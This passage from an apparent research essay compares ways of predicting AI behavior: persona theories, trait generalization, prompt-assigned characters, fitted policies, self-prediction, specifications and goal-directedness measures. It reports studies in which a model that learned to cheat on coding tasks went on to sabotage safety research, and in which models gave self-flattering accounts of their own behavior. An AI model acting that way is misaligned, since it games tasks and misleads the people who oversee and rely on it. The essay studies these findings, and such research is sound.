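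When researchers changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer caused broad misbehavior. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short statement of the theory, describes a similar result. A Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, but not when the training prompts asked it to cheat. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

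These comparisons are good evidence because the code stays the same and only what it implies about its author changes. Someone who prefers plain mappings could answer that the prompts differ too, so the model may have learned to write bad code only on request. That would explain why the misbehavior stays confined when the prompts ask for bad code, but not why it spreads when they don't. The persona explanation has a weakness, since one can choose the character after seeing the result. Insecure code could also come from an incompetent programmer, who would make other mistakes but have no particular reason to want world domination.

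The persona selection model also has a hedge. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that the sum was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was correct. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the underlying model was trying to portray the Assistant and failed, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. The persona selection model then predicts that the Assistant will stay in character unless the system portraying it malfunctions, which recalls Schiffer's view of hedges. Researchers can sometimes test this explanation. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it cannot count them, it should also miscount them when it writes for other characters.

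More serious exceptions would arise if something other than the Assistant had goals. For example, training a system to keep users engaged might produce a mechanism that switches between characters until one of them holds the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted to. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant explains. In one experiment with a puzzling result, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, so the Assistant's preferences apparently affected what the model wrote for the user.

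### How far a trained trait spreads

The persona selection model predicts that a trait will spread from one subject to another, but not how far. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this in five models. They trained the models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. If *p* is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and *q* the rate on another, the results fell close to a line:

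Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Suppose that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, which are invented values. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time should then give unsafe repair advice 31 percent of the time. If the medical rate rises to 84 percent, the repair rate should rise to 54 percent.

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted models of different sizes from different developers. Mukherjee and colleagues also fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for excessive flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was a clear exception. When it learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, its medical advice changed much less than the other models' did, with a slope of 0.16 compared with 0.39 to 0.66.

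Another of their results is hard to explain with the persona selection model. Training changes the numerical settings in a language model's many layers, and unsafe advice spread less when the researchers trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three. The training examples were the same in both cases, so they were equally good evidence of a malicious character. A defender could say that the last layers have less influence on how the language model represents the Assistant, but the prediction then depends on the language model's internal structure as well as on the character.

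*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) tries to explain why some behavior stays in the context where a model learned it. Zhao and Wu propose that a default character influences a model in every context, while more local characters influence it only in some. The effects of training that changes the default character should therefore spread widely. Across 120 trained models, the more similar the character in the training context was to the default one, the more narrowly the behavior tended to spread, with a correlation of 0.72 between similarity and narrowness for Qwen3-4B.

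Other researchers predict the effects of training from values, which are partly like traits and partly like desires. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, trained models on one value at a time, and measured how much each model's adherence to the others changed. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the patterns of activity inside a model as it applied the values predicted them much better (0.45), although the highest possible correlation for this kind of prediction was about 0.89.

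This somewhat supports Churchland's suspicion that everyday words group mental states in the wrong way. But the comparison of descriptions was crude because it relied on a program that turns short texts into lists of numbers. The program's predictions improved substantially when Liu and colleagues gave it examples of behavior that followed or violated each value. So the problem may be the brief definitions of values rather than the idea that models have values.

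### Characters assigned by a prompt

Many users give an agent a character by describing one in the prompt. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, tested how well such descriptions predict behavior when the task changes. They built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion. In each game an agent could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around. Three models played the games with ten characters, such as "methodical and thorough".

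The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the character did. Agents talked more in the medical story, read more in the computer story and ran more tests in the crime story, even where this did not help them. The characters mattered within a single story, but a program trained to recognize the ten characters in one story identified them in another only 10.4 percent of the time, barely better than the 10 percent expected from guessing.

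The descriptions that carried over from story to story named an action. An agent that "prefers learning through conversation" talked more in every story, while one inclined to "high-level thinking" showed no consistent pattern. When Wang and colleagues replaced the concrete words in one of the successful descriptions with abstract ones, its consistency across stories fell by 95 percent. Persona descriptions thus worked best when they most resembled policy descriptions. Westra had made the related point that a person's traits predict little unless one knows how that person sees the situation.

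Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found a similar limit with 57 attributes, such as tolerance for risk. They measured how much each attribute changed a model's choice between two answers, and how further training altered that effect. In some models, a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and type of task predicted answers to new questions better than a single multiplier did. But multipliers taken from one model and rescaled for another predicted worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 attempts. Rewording the prompts also made earlier measurements less useful.

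Researchers can also derive characters from agents' past behavior. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, sorted 41,300 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, into five types and wrote a character for each. They then simulated a discussion among the characters and could match 75 percent of the messages to the right character, compared with 20 percent by chance. But because the characters produced those messages, the result does not show that the characters predict what the agents on Moltbook will post next.

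### Policies fitted to data

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, predict behavior without describing a character or a mind. They studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and trained a second network to forecast, from a single run, how likely the model was to give the same answer again and how much the answer depended on each part of the question. To get the correct values, they ran the model ten times on each question, and ten more times with each part removed.

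The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two general models that read the same reasoning as ordinary text, and they used less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated computing power. The forecasts about removed parts are claims about what would have happened if the question had been different, so such counterfactuals do not require a description in terms of beliefs.

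The comparison favors the forecasters, however, because each one started as a copy of the model it was predicting and was trained on many examples of that model's behavior, while the general models had no such training. The forecasters also had exceptions, since they needed up to 600 further training steps for an unfamiliar collection of problems. Someone who knows that Tom wants a beer, by contrast, can predict what he will do in a new house without first watching him there. The problems covered mathematics, factual claims and logic, so the results do not show how well the method would predict an agent's behavior in a long task.

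### Asking a model to predict itself

An easier way to predict what a model will do is to ask it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, and nine sets of behavioral tests. One set measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, with a separate rate for each academic subject. Blandfort and Pawar compared predicted rates with measured ones and included baselines that used no information about the model being predicted.

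| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, from the same kind of description | 0.16 |
| Its report about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its report about capable AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
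| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's report about itself was thus no better than its report about AI agents in general, which amounts to a persona description of a typical assistant. Asking about the model itself mostly made the answers more flattering. When a high rate was harmful, models that worked from a description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

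Poor self-reports would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing particular to know about each one. So Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much behavior is specific to a model. If other models' behavior correlates with a model's own at *r*, and measurement error limits any correlation to *c*, the specific share is 1 − (*r*/*c*)². With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, for example, the share is 56 percent. Their estimates ranged from about 4 percent on tests of academic ability to about 97 percent on tests of whether agents follow the rules of a task. Self-reports from a description were nearly useless on those rule-following tests, where there was most to learn about the particular model, and correlated with behavior at only 0.01 and 0.08.

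These results are consistent with Smolin and Wilder's finding that strong models' judgments of probability predicted their decisions well, because those judgments were about things like a patient's illness, not about the models themselves. Similarly, a person may know where the beer is and still misjudge how often he drinks. Blandfort and Pawar came closer to testing the desire half of the generalization by presenting situations as conflicts between a model's stated values. Predictions made this way correlated with behavior at 0.09, which suggests that a model's account of its values is weak evidence of what it will do.

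### Written rules as predictions

Developers publish written specifications and train their models to follow them, but a model's behavior can't be predicted from a specification alone, because a specification consists of what Dray called principles of action. A prediction also requires an empirical premise like Hempel's, that this model usually does what the specification requires.

*SpecEval* (2025) describes the first systematic audit of models against their own developers' specifications. One language model writes test prompts for each statement in a specification, the model under test responds, and another model judges whether the response complies. The audit's premise is that significant gaps remain between what developers promise and what their models do. Part of any measured gap may come from the judge model's errors, since specifications include traits that are hard to assess, such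 as empathy and "rational optimism".

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a test that avoids this problem by offering a fixed choice. Each of its 678 items describes a situation and four actions, one of which follows a particular article of a constitution while the others violate it. The model does not see the constitution, and each wrong action comes with a plausible ethical justification, so general good sense should not be enough to find the right one. However, the test measures what a model chooses when given options, and Mythos 5 showed that a model can answer questions about harm correctly and still cause harm during a long task.

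### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to compare descriptions of a system that mention goals with descriptions that do not. They call a system a device when they describe it by how it responds to inputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, while a thermostat could be treated as either. A program that plays the board game Go is easier to predict as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its internal settings.

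In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four colored balloons. As a device, it chooses each move according to its last move and what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible contexts. As an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from occasional errors. If both descriptions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes's rule gives

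P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

Each score below is the negative logarithm of the probability that a description assigns to the triangle's moves, so lower is better. The score is the sum of how unexpected each move was, given the earlier ones.

| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
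| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 means the agent description made its route about 940 times as probable as the device description did. The device description did worse because it had to allow for many possible responses in each context, and the agent description for only four goals and some errors.

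The triangle that changed its target is relevant to the excuse that Tom changed his mind. Orseau and colleagues allowed changes of goal, but assigned a change at step *t* a prior probability of only 1/(*t* + 1), so each change made the score worse. The agent description still scored much better than the device description. Without this allowance, the agent description scored 92.14, and the device description would have scored better.

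The method compares a particular set of goals with a particular set of devices, and a richer set of either could change the result. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also points out that Orseau and colleagues tested it only in small grids.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal improves predictions compared with guessing at random. In their example, a mouse goes toward a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese has a value *U* of 1 and missing it a value of −1. They predict each action *d* with

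P(*d*) = exp(β*U*(*d*)) / [exp(β*U*(toward)) + exp(β*U*(away))],

where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probabilities is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse's goal-directedness is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, which recalls Tom's mirror image. If we allow goals that concern only the mouse's own movements, any mouse with fixed habits gets the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by measuring goals for outcomes instead of actions. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very informative.

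A high score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not show that a goal predicts behavior better than a rule. "It moves to the side where the cheese is" predicts the mouse's behavior just as well as "It wants the cheese". The two descriptions make different predictions only in new situations, such as when a wall blocks the direct path. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure applies only to the range of situations in which one has observed the system.

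### Scoring all three descriptions

No published study appears to have scored belief-desire, persona and policy descriptions on the same held-out behavior of an AI agent. Blandfort and Pawar come closest by comparing predictions based on stated values, a generic assistant and other models' behavior. But the predictions from other models' behavior used measurements from the tests themselves, while those from values used only a description.

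An invented example can show what a direct comparison would involve. Suppose that an AI agent decides on refunds for a shop whose rule is to accept returns within 30 days. Before the test, three observers write down how likely the agent is to approve each request:

- The belief-desire observer assumes that the agent wants to approve valid claims only, and considers what it has reason to believe about each one.
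- The persona observer assumes that the agent is kind and eager to please.
- The policy observer has a table of past decisions, sorted by the date on the receipt and the tone of the request.

All the figures below are invented.

| Request | Belief-desire | Persona | Policy | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time, polite | 90% | 95% | 98% | Approved |
| Late, polite | 10% | 40% | 5% | Refused |
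| Late, from a customer in distress | 10% | 80% | 60% | Approved |
| On time, but a note warns that the receipt is forged | 10% | 60% | 98% | Refused |
| **Total score** | **−2.62** | **−1.70** | **−4.49** | |

The score for each request is the natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to what happened, so totals closer to zero are better. Someone who said 50 percent every time would score −2.77. The policy observer predicts the forged receipt case badly because the table has no column for warnings, and this leaves it with a total below −2.77. The belief-desire observer predicts that case best but is badly wrong about the distressed customer.

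The persona observer has the best total only because each kind of request occurs once. Suppose instead that 100 requests include 80 that are on time and polite, 18 that are late and polite, and one of each of the other kinds. The policy observer then has the best total, with scores of about −7.0 for policy, −12.7 for belief-desire and −14.4 for persona. Which description predicts best therefore depends on how often the test includes requests unlike those the agent usually encounters.

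This kind of scoring also requires each observer to estimate how often exceptions occur, because "the agent will refuse late requests, other things being equal" can't be scored without an estimate of how often other things are equal. For a fair test with a real agent, the observers would need the same information and would have to commit to their predictions before seeing the results. The persona observer would also have to decide whether a kind agent would believe the warning about the forged receipt, and the persona description would then include a prediction from beliefs and desires.
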